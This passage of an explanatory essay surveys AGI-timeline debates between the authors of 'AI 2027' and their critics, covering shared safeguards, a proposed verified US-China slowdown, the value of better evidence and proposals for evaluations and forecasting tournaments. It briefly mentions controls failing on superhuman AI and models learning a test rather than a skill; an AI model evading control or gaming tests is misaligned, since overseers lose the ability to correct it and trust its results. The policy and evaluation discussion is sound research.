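*AI 2027* and its critics also agree on measures beyond openness and audits. Kapoor and colleagues want stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for independent safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose giving today's AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres. These measures would help with fraud, accidents and cyberattacks even if AGI never arrived, and they cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

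Support from both sides doesn't guarantee that their shared assumptions are right. In November 2025, both sides expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious, because AI proved famous conjectures in 2026.

The two sides disagree about which safeguards would work on AGI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can help manage AI even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Kokotajlo's group expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

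They also disagree about slowing down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues published in July. The plan calls for an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that the move to superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. A slowdown would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so it has much greater downsides than an audit and requires a higher chance of early AGI to justify it.

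Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 calls for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty. Their disagreement about a pause is partly about dates and partly about how well powerful AIs would treat people.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two goals that people with different forecasts could share. The first is that people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and the second is that rival powers stay stable enough to make that possible. Few people would object to either goal, but those who accept both could still disagree about whether a slowdown would help to achieve them.

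### Paying for better evidence

The first table can also show the value of better evidence. A government with the pooled credence of 35% faces an expected cost of $34 billion if it spends now. If it knew when AGI would arrive, it would spend only if the date was early, for an expected cost of 0.35 × $60 billion, or $21 billion. Knowing the date is therefore worth up to $13 billion. The maximum falls to $6 billion at a credence of 15% and $9 billion at 55%, because a government that is already fairly sure what to do gains less from knowing the date.

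Some research could narrow the disagreement, though none can reveal the date. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to record, in a common format, how many experiments their agents run, how often the agents make mistakes and which problems researchers give them. These records could show whether AI has automated half of the research, and whether it has begun to choose research directions as well as carry out instructions. That would help to test Kokotajlo's forecast, but it would do little to resolve LeCun's crux. Companies may be reluctant to go first because competitors and regulators could use the information. Sarma and colleagues therefore think companies may need an industry agreement or help from government.

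Independent evaluators can find flaws in a company's reasoning as well as in its data. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was that the argument left out how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. Evaluators could reveal more if companies made fewer redactions.

Controlled experiments can test people's beliefs about their own work, as METR's randomised trial of developers did. In METR's survey, workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but a survey alone can't show whether they were right. New trials would need to get around the developers' reluctance to work without AI.

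Sarma and colleagues also propose tests with new questions every month and answers hidden from developers, which would help show whether a model has learned a skill or just the test. Independent teams could rebuild the main forecasting models and vary their assumptions. Doing this early with Cotra's model might have drawn more attention to its estimate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved badly wrong.

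Forecasting tournaments with questions that resolve within two years could help people decide whom to trust. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran one from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Kapoor and colleagues are looking for measurements that would show early whether the world is heading for the scenario in *AI 2027* or for gradual change.

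Many of these projects would take years and might finish too late if AGI arrives soon. Disclosure could come fastest, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already collect much of the data.
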